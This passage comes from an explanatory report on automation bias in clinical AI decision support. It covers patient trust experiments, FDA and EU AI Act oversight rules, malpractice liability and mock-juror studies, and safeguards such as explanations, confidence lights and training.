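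The American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,692 physicians in early 2026 suggests that demand for governance is widespread. When asked what would help them adopt AI, 88% of physicians said validation of safety and effectiveness was important, and 86% said the same of data privacy assurances. Most (85%) wanted to be consulted about AI in their practice or to be responsible for adopting it, and 92% wanted more training. However, only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, while summaries and paperwork were more common uses. Many may therefore have been thinking of tools that do not advise on patient care.

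### What patients choose

The best quantitative comparison of kinds of governance comes from patients. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a medical centre would photograph the rash, and an AI would give an initial diagnosis.

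Each person saw six pairs of possible visits, chose one from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. This produced 36,000 rated visits. The researchers randomly varied six features of each visit: how accurate the AI was, what data its developers had used, whether a clinician was present, and whether each of three bodies had approved or certified the AI. This design, called a *conjoint experiment*, shows how much each feature matters without asking people directly.

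Because the visits varied at random, those with a clinician and those without were alike on average in every other way. The 18.4-percentage-point difference in how often people chose them is therefore the effect of the clinician. Since people chose half of all visits, they must have chosen roughly 59% of those with a clinician and 41% of those without.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in how often people chose it |
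|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI trained on data representing the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
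| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 points |

The ratings of trust followed almost the same pattern. Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but that conclusion depends partly on the comparison they chose. The 32.5-point difference is between the best AI and one that was worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly offer. An AI better than a specialist gained only 7.7 points over one about as good as a specialist, almost the same as the gain from local certification.

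The experiment also probably understates the value of governance, because participants were told how accurate the AI was. Real patients could know this only if someone had tested the AI. The table therefore shows how much reassurance approval and certification add for people who already know how well the AI performs.

Local certification had the smallest effect, although a local test is the best evidence of how a tool performs on a hospital's own patients. Perhaps people recognised the FDA and the Mayo Clinic and doubted that a local hospital had the expertise. How much a check reassures the public is therefore a poor guide to whether a hospital should pay for it.

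The study is limited as evidence about hospitals. It covered a fairly minor condition, and people who make choices in an online survey may behave differently when they are ill. It did not test combinations of features, so the three effects of approval and certification should not be added together. It measured which visit people preferred and did not test whether they or their clinicians would recognise a wrong diagnosis.

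### Whether governance improves reliance

Hospitals may hope that good governance will make clinicians trust a tool, use it, and rely on it appropriately, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

There is reasonable evidence that governance raises trust. In an experiment by Bracic and colleagues, it raised trust among patients making hypothetical choices, and clinicians in Singapore and Jordan say it raises their own trust. The closest experiment with clinicians is the MedAssist study by Kim and colleagues, but it varied the length of the tool's description, not whether a hospital had tested or approved the tool.

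The evidence that governance raises use is weaker. Some of the Singapore doctors said they would not have accepted the software without institutional support, and physicians in the AMA survey said validation would help them adopt AI. Comparing hospitals can't easily confirm this. Hospitals in larger systems test their models more often than independent hospitals and are much more likely to use predictive AI (86% compared with 37%), but they could do both because they have more money and staff.

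A limited search found no study that varied a hospital's governance and measured whether clinicians then followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. The claim that governance makes reliance more appropriate therefore has no direct support.

Greater trust and use alone would not establish it. The invented radiologist was right on 79 of 100 scans with a tool that was right on 80. Suppose her hospital now endorses the tool, and she becomes much more willing to change her answer when its answer differs from hers.

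| | Before endorsement | After endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected by right advice | 14 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Right first answers abandoned for wrong advice | 5 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Under-reliance | 42% | 21% |
| Over-reliance | 36% | 79% |
| Final answers right | 79 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

A survey would show that the clinician trusted the tool more, and the hospital's records would show that she followed it more often, but she would be slightly less accurate than before. The result would be better if the hospital's testing had also improved the tool, because it would give her wrong advice less often.

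### How endorsement could increase over-reliance

A hospital approves a tool because it performs well enough on average, but that is little help to a clinician deciding whether the tool is right about one patient. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, stating the AI's overall accuracy seemed to make people more willing to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. A hospital's endorsement could easily have the same effect, since it is even less specific than an accuracy figure.

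Endorsement may also lead clinicians to believe that someone else is checking. The Singapore doctors felt safer because a radiologist would read every X-ray. This is sensible if the radiologist reads each one independently, but the report on an X-ray labelled normal might not arrive until the next day, after the patient had gone home. In a hospital where the radiologist also sees the software's label, both doctors could rely on the same wrong label, and each might take the other's agreement as confirmation.

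*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, cites three studies in which patients were more likely to trust AI when their clinical team endorsed it. If a nurse trusts a tool because the hospital does, and a patient trusts it because the nurse does, neither has independently judged whether it works.

Fear of blame could have a similar effect even on clinicians who doubt the advice. The Jordanian cardiologist expected that if he overruled an AI and the patient did badly, people would ask why he had not followed it. That question is harder to answer once the hospital has approved the tool. An intensive care nurse in the same study said it was difficult to tell a doctor that the AI behind an order might be wrong, and that nurses "carry risk but not authority". If a hospital approves a tool without making it acceptable to challenge its advice, the people most likely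 to notice a mistake may not speak up.

A hospital's approval of a tool can also remain in place after the evidence behind it no longer applies. If staff trust a tool because the hospital approved it last year, and the hospital then changes its scanner, they have no reason to trust the tool less until someone repeats the test and tells them the result.

Endorsement might have only a small effect. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, labelling advice as AI lowered radiologists' opinion of it without clearly changing their accuracy. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), AI advice significantly changed the drug doses that 86 intensive care doctors chose, but their attitudes to AI did not predict its influence. Endorsement might likewise change what clinicians say about a tool more than how they use it. It could also help where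 clinicians trust a good tool too little. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study would have benefited from more trust, as long as they did not also become much more willing to follow wrong advice.

Before launching a tool, a hospital could measure how its endorsement affects reliance by running an experiment in which some of the tool's advice is wrong. The hospital would tell a random half of the clinicians that it had tested and approved the tool, and tell the other half only that it was considering the tool. If endorsement made reliance more appropriate, the first group would correct more of their wrong first answers than the second group, without abandoning more of their right ones.

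## How regulation and legal liability affect reliance

Regulators in the United States and the European Union recognise automation bias as a danger of decision support, and have responded mainly by making sure that clinicians can check or overrule a tool's advice. But malpractice law can increase reliance, because a doctor who expects to be blamed for overruling a tool has a reason to follow it even when she doubts it.

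### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and the legal definition of a device covers a lot of software. The 21st Century Cures Act took some decision support out of that definition. Software falls outside it if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
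3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion is the independent-review test. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the data the software uses, and describe in plain language how it works and how well it performed in validation. It also recommends that the software identify gaps in an individual patient's data.

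Two of the agency's examples show what the test requires. One program ranks cancer drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It is not a device, because it gives the clinician the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but does neither of these things, so it is a device. It would be a device even if its rankings were as accurate as the cancer program's, because the test concerns what the clinician can see.

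The four kinds of tool introduced at the start fare differently under the guidance.

| Tool | Is it a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy alert | No, if the prescriber can review its basis | It compares the order with the patient's record and the drug's label |
| Clot detector | Yes | It analyses a medical image |
| Sepsis alert | Yes | It warns of a life-threatening condition, and the decision is urgent |
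| Language model that suggests diagnoses | Unclear | FDA has not explained how chatbots for clinicians fit the criteria |

The last row follows the law firm Covington's interpretation in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Developers of devices may have to satisfy FDA before selling them, and Bracic and colleagues found that FDA approval also reassures patients. For software outside the device definition, clinicians have to do much of the checking that FDA would otherwise do.

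### What FDA changed in 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance used automation bias to interpret the third criterion. The agency reasoned that clinicians are more likely to over-rely on software that offers a single answer rather than a list of options, and that urgency makes this worse because they have no time to consider alternatives. It therefore treated software that gave one specific answer or supported urgent decisions as directing the clinician's judgement, and classified it as a device.

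FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The agency now declines to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program could recommend one approved drug for the clinician to consider. Covington notes that the old approach seemed to force developers to add alternatives that no doctor should choose. It also notes that FDA has not explained how to decide when only one option is appropriate.

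This exception is vulnerable to the software's errors about the patient, because whether only one drug is appropriate depends on the patient. If the record contains a mistaken diagnosis, the program may present only one drug when a list might have made the doctor reconsider.

FDA still oversees software that supports urgent decisions, but now under the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency also moved its discussion of automation bias to that criterion, where it repeats the warning about urgency but not the one about single answers.

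The guidance offers little evidence for either warning, citing one 2004 conference paper on automation bias in time-critical systems. In the pathology experiment described earlier, the experts relied slightly more on the AI under time pressure, which gives some support to the warning about urgency. None of the wrong-advice experiments described so far compared a single answer with a list, so it is hard to predict whether the new leniency will increase over-reliance.

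### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to act on.

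These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14.

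The later date, August 2028, probably matters more to hospitals. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among the products with that deadline, and much high-risk decision support is likely to be in that group. A European hospital that buys a clot detector today therefore can't assume the developer designed it to meet Article 14.

### Disclosure rules for record systems

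Many American hospitals get predictive tools from the company that supplies their electronic records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies these record systems, and its HTI-1 rule required their developers to disclose how the tools work. In Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the government said this would let clinical users assess an algorithm's fairness, validity, effectiveness and safety. Certified systems supported care in more than 96% of US hospitals.

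From January 2025, developers had to make 31 facts about each predictive tool available to its users. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these "source attributes" included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. People often call the resulting document a *model card*. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

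ONC is now withdrawing these requirements through a new rule, HTI-5, which it finalised on 26 October 2026. The final rule is narrower than the proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34. But it still ends the model card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). It takes effect 60 days after publication, which works out as 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The disclosure requirements are therefore still in force in early December, but only for a few more weeks.

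ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, by the law firm Reed Smith. Kim and colleagues' MedAssist experiment offers some support for this view where individual clinicians are concerned, because a longer description of a tool, including an accuracy figure, did not noticeably change physicians' trust.

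A hospital committee could make much better use of the same facts. Before switching on a sepsis model, for instance, it would want to know how the developer had defined sepsis and which patients the model had been tested on, both of which mattered a great deal for the Epic Sepsis Model. Hospitals can still ask vendors for this information, as the Joint Commission and CHAI advise, but a small hospital's request may carry less force than a federal rule did.

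### Do clinicians review what they can review?

All these rules rely on clinicians reviewing a tool's advice when they can and noticing when it is wrong. FDA's test concerns what the software is intended to make possible, while Article 14 covers what the people overseeing a system are able to do. FDA comes closest to checking actual behaviour when it says that developers may sometimes need to test usability.

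In experiments, people have often followed wrong advice even when they could check it. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students followed most of the false prescribing alerts, although they could have checked each one in the built-in drug reference. An alert with a drug reference beside it is close to the FDA's idea of software that a clinician can review.

Some clinicians review the evidence behind a recommendation and still reach the wrong conclusion. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to assess the CORA assistant's citations, yet they often abandoned a correct answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's incorrect one. More disclosure would not obviously help, since these physicians had already looked at the evidence and misjudged it.

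The assumption holds for some clinicians. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, and the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study seldom gave up a right answer. But the dermatologists' independence also meant that they seldom corrected their wrong answers.

The FDA could test its assumption by asking developers to include wrong advice in their usability tests and report how often clinicians caught it. A program could display all the recommended information and still fail, while one with a much shorter explanation might pass if it drew attention to the one fact the clinician needed to check.

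### The clinician's legal position

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor and that this caused an injury. Agreeing or disagreeing with software does not settle either point. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on how AI changes the standard, so the table below applies the general principles to the four possible cases.

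| What the doctor does | Likely result for the patient | Doctor's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | Benefits | Little reason for a claim |
| Rejects wrong advice | Avoids harm | Little reason for a claim |
| Follows wrong advice | May be harmed | The patient's lawyer can argue that a careful doctor would have noticed the mistake |
| Rejects right advice | May be harmed | The patient's lawyer can point out that the software found what the doctor missed |

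A doctor doesn't know at the time whether the system's advice is right, so she risks either following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Her incentive to follow it depends partly on which mistake a jury would punish more.

Physicians will probably take most of the blame for errors involving AI. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the companies that sell the AI, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators. The researchers argue that responsibility shifts to physicians because people think they control how the technology is used.

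### What mock jurors decided

The best evidence on how jurors might judge these cases comes from a study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, which *NEJM AI* published in May 2025 and Bettelheim reported in November 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 1,334 US adults to versions of a fictional lawsuit, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In one lawsuit, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

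In one study, participants considered versions of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version, but the AI's role varied. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

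In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein concludes that rejecting a correct AI flag may be worse for a radiologist than having had no AI at all. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the abnormality, their agreement gave the radiologist little legal protection, according to the notes for an episode of the podcast Code & Cure.

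Participants were more forgiving when they learned how often the AI was wrong, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports. One figure they saw was the *false discovery rate*, the share of flags that are false (100% minus the positive predictive value). In the teleradiology network described earlier, 79% of the haemorrhage detector's flags were false. A radiologist there who dismissed a flag would have a much better defence if the jury knew this, so local validation could protect a hospital's staff as well as its patients.

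The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% of those told that the radiologist had reviewed the scan once found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those told that the radiologist had reviewed it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

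The second review did not change the radiologist's answer, so participants were giving credit for effort. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, suggests in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such results when deciding whether to require a particular workflow. Hospitals would need to check separately whether the workflow prevents errors.

### Which way the incentive pushes

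The juror results give radiologists a reason to act on the AI's flags but much less reason to accept its all-clears. Rejecting a correct flag looks bad in court, while acting on a false one usually leads to an extra scan, which seldom results in a lawsuit. Two of the radiologists in Kim, Schramm and colleagues' aneurysm experiment said they would feel this pressure.

Bernstein expects more *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from liability. If a radiologist recommended follow-up for every scan flagged by the teleradiology network's detector, nearly four patients without a bleed would receive that recommendation for each patient with one. But the same pressure could improve care when clinicians ignore a tool too often.

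These experiments only partly measure the incentive to follow the AI. Participants read a written summary, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Both lawsuits also concerned a missed abnormality, so the experiments did not test how jurors would treat a doctor who acted on a false flag and injured a patient, for example through unnecessary surgery. Liability for such injuries could weaken the incentive.

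In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. The call came shortly after ONC decided to stop requiring such disclosure from developers of record systems. A shield might make doctors less afraid to overrule a tool, but it might also make them less careful about following one if they no longer expected to be held liable for the result.

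### Does keeping a record change what radiologists do?

A lawyer can use a radiologist's disagreement with the AI only if a record of it exists. Bernstein's team tested the effect of such a record in an experiment published in 2023. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided for each patient whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

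The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three they saw a label of "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong, labeling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal".

In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. In another, they said the results would be deleted. In the last session, the results would again stay in the file, but the program also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it labelled an X-ray abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who guessed that they might be studying his or her behaviour.

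| Condition | Cancers missed, of the four labelled "normal" | Unneeded follow-up, of the eight healthy patients labelled "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels led to far more errors than keeping the results on record did. When the results were kept and no box was shown, wrong labels raised the rate of unneeded follow-up by about 35 percentage points. Promising to delete the results reduced that increase by only 5.5 points. This reduction was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but with five radiologists and eight patients it amounts to about two decisions out of 40. The difference in missed cancers was similar in size and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

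Consistent with the juror studies, radiologists seemed more willing to go along with a false flag when their disagreement would be on file, but the evidence is weak. Bernstein's team suspects that the effect would be larger in practice because nobody in the experiment could be sued. That is plausible, but the experimenter also read each AI result aloud to remind radiologists whether it would be kept or deleted, and few would be reminded so often at work.

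The box seemed to help more. When results were kept, missed cancers fell from 33.0% without the box to 20.7% with it (p = 0.04), while the fall in unneeded follow-up was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The benefit for missed cancers is odd, because the program drew no box on X-rays that it labelled normal. The researchers suggest that boxes saved effort on the flagged X-rays and left the radiologists with more attention for the others. Practice could also explain it, because the researchers randomised the order of the other two AI sessions but always put the session with boxes last.

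Deleting AI results might encourage independent judgement, but the hospital could no longer check how often its staff follow wrong advice. A radiologist who had sensibly agreed with the software, or had good grounds to overrule it, would also have no record to show a court.

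## Choosing safeguards against automation bias

Besides approving a tool and keeping records of its use, a hospital can choose what appears beside the tool's advice, when the advice appears, how often the tool interrupts people, and what staff learn before using it.

A good safeguard makes clinicians doubt wrong advice more than right advice. Suppose a stern warning makes the invented radiologist half as likely to change her answer when her tool disagrees with her. She abandons two or three right answers instead of five, but corrects only seven wrong ones instead of 14, so her score falls from 79 out of 100 to about 74 or 75. A study that measured only over-reliance would make the warning look successful, because she abandons fewer right answers.

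### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help clinicians notice when a tool's reason for its conclusion makes no sense. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read case histories and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

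Participants assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps, which for that model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density rather than the lungs.

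Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave more than a third of the loss. Most of the loss came from participants diagnosing diseases the patients did not have (lower specificity).

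Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the flaws in the heatmaps to be obvious, but they may not have been to people who did not know what to look for. Two-thirds of the participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A clinician who sees a highlighted spine has to realise both that the model is estimating age and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

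In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations of the individual case worked better than general ones. In one experiment behind this finding, 220 US physicians, most of them trainees, received eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional assistant called ChestAId, and the advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own.

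When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical examples. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians also spent about four seconds less on advice that came with a box, and accepted it more readily whether it was right or wrong. The box seems to have worked mainly by making advice easier to accept, which is a benefit if the tool is usually right. All the advice in the experiment came with an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind was better than none.

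Reviews of the wider research explain why hospitals often overestimate this safeguard. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions, and only two found that they did. In Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

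Explanations can raise trust without improving judgement when clinicians treat being given a reason as a sign that the AI is competent and do not check it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments that found this. Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In a study described by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists often did so with an AI's output. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 clinicians, an interactive tool that let them inspect its reasoning made them more confident but not significantly more accurate.

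The best result in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, where radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the explanations helped by reducing false alarms. If that detection rate is the sensitivity, specificity was about 77% with explanations and 68% without. A radiologist can see that a highlighted spot is harmless, but a heatmap is much less help in finding a lesion the AI has missed.

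More detailed AI explanations do not necessarily make clinicians more accurate. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, accuracy fell as the AI's explanations became more elaborate. In another study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The 0.8-point gain after adding the heatmap could be due to chance, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their answers after seeing it were wrong.

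The two designs that reduced acceptance of wrong advice made clinicians compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap. These studies had only 10 and 16 clinicians, so a hospital should treat both designs as promising ideas to test. Both also require more reading, which would add considerable time to a list of 100 scans.

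### Warning cues

A warning cue marks the advice that most needs checking. The best trial is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi's group posted in June 2026. All 72 physicians in the trial had trained in using AI. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

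One safeguard combined a figure showing how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests with a red, orange or green light rating each recommendation. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is an average over all six cases. If the cues made no difference in the three cases with correct advice, they raised scores by about 15 points in the three with errors. In the group's earlier trial, errors in three of six recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14 points overall, so the cues may have prevented about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the physicians and the ChatGPT model were different. The scoring rules, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, gave up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis and one point or less for every other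 item, so the gain probably came more from better final diagnoses than from better lists of evidence.

Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the colour of the light. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was at or above that figure but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

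The next table uses invented ratings and assumes that ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests is 80%. The advice is wrong in every row.

| What the three models notice | Ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three see the error | 30%, 40%, 50% | 40% | Red |
| One sees the error | 20%, 95%, 95% | 70% | Red |
| None sees the error | 90%, 95%, 100% | 95% | Orange |
| None sees the error, and all are certain | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

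A flag from a single model can turn the light red, so the system is fairly robust when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of the three models misses one error in five. All three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time if their failures were independent, and 20% of the time if they always failed on the same errors. The actual rate for any set of models lies between these figures, and language models trained on much the same medical texts could well make the same mistakes.

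A green light on wrong advice could be worse than no light. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, misleadingly high confidence scores and accuracy figures for similar past cases made wrong advice more persuasive.

The light probably worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital, because the researchers had planted the errors. GPT-5.1 would have had a good chance of detecting an error planted in its recommendation, but less chance of detecting its own. Before buying such a system, a hospital could collect some of the tool's real mistakes and check what colour each one gets.

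The trial also tested the two cues only together. The light is more likely to have helped, since Behzad and colleagues found that stating an AI's overall accuracy did not help people judge when to follow it. An overall average for six cases can't show whether the cues also made physicians reject some correct advice. That would be the main drawback to watch for, along with the expense of running extra models on every recommendation and the risk that staff stop noticing a light that is often red.

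### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

A clinician who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the tool's can compare the two. She may also notice evidence that she would have skipped if the tool's advice had come first. But she may become attached to her own answer and ignore better advice.

*From Tool to Teammate*, the trial in which clinicians and a customised GPT assessed the same cases, compared physicians who could use the GPT from the start with physicians who had to answer first. The second group answered with their usual resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the GPT and could revise them. Physicians who could use the GPT from the start scored about three points higher overall, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points).

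Clinicians who saw the GPT's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also took slightly less time, averaging 631 seconds per case compared with 688, though this difference could be due to chance. Jackson and colleagues found one other study that tested the order among the 45 they reviewed, and it also favoured seeing the advice first.

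These results do not show that seeing advice first is safer. The GPT alone scored almost 90% and the researchers planted no errors, so whichever order made physicians follow it more closely would naturally raise their scores. Even so, among the physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52 after they consulted the GPT.

The experiments with wrong advice described earlier disagree on whether it helps clinicians to answer before seeing the advice. Answering first seemed to protect the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study but did little for the radiologists in Pesapane's. Hospitals could sensibly show the advice first when a tool is much more accurate than the staff, and ask staff to answer first when they are good at the task and have time to do it. No trial comparing the two orders has varied how often the advice is wrong, so hospitals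 lack the evidence they would need to decide when to switch from one order to the other.

When clinicians answer first, their answer can influence a language model's. The GPT was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Even so, in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them, compared with 3% when it was not. The model's second opinion therefore partly repeated the physician's own, and the physician could easily mistake it for independent confirmation. Software can avoid this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has produced its own.

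### Training

Training could teach clinicians how a tool fails and how to check its advice, but there is little evidence that it does. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had received 20 hours of AI training. The trial of warning cues also suggests that training may not be enough, since the cues still made a difference when everyone had at least ten hours of training.

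Neither trial had an untrained group, so training may have prevented some errors, but Jackson and colleagues' review gives little reason to think so. In the review, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it. Of the two studies that related knowledge of AI to performance, one found no effect and the other found a harmful one. People who know more about AI may use it more confidently without being better at spotting its mistakes.

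Warnings about a specific tool have worked slightly better. Strong warnings about computer marks reduced false alarms but did not reliably reduce missed cancers. Training could also fill gaps in clinicians' knowledge, such as not knowing that an AI can be biased. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether clinicians who knew this would have read the heatmaps better.

Practice with feedback may be more useful than lectures. A hospital could give staff 30 past cases, including some the tool got wrong, and tell them after each one whether the tool's advice was right. Berger and colleagues' analysis suggests that such feedback helps people combine their judgement with an AI's, but none of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

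The time training takes is easier to calculate than its benefit. Giving 100 physicians 20 hours of training takes 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's full-time work. A hospital should still teach staff what a tool is for and what it can't detect, because they can't use it sensibly otherwise. But it should not count the training as protection against automation bias until it has tested how staff respond to wrong advice.

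### Thresholds and display

Explanations and warning lights usually appear only when there is advice to explain or rate, so they do little to prevent omission errors, in which clinicians miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Lowering the threshold for a flag is the most direct way to reduce these errors, but it also produces more false flags.

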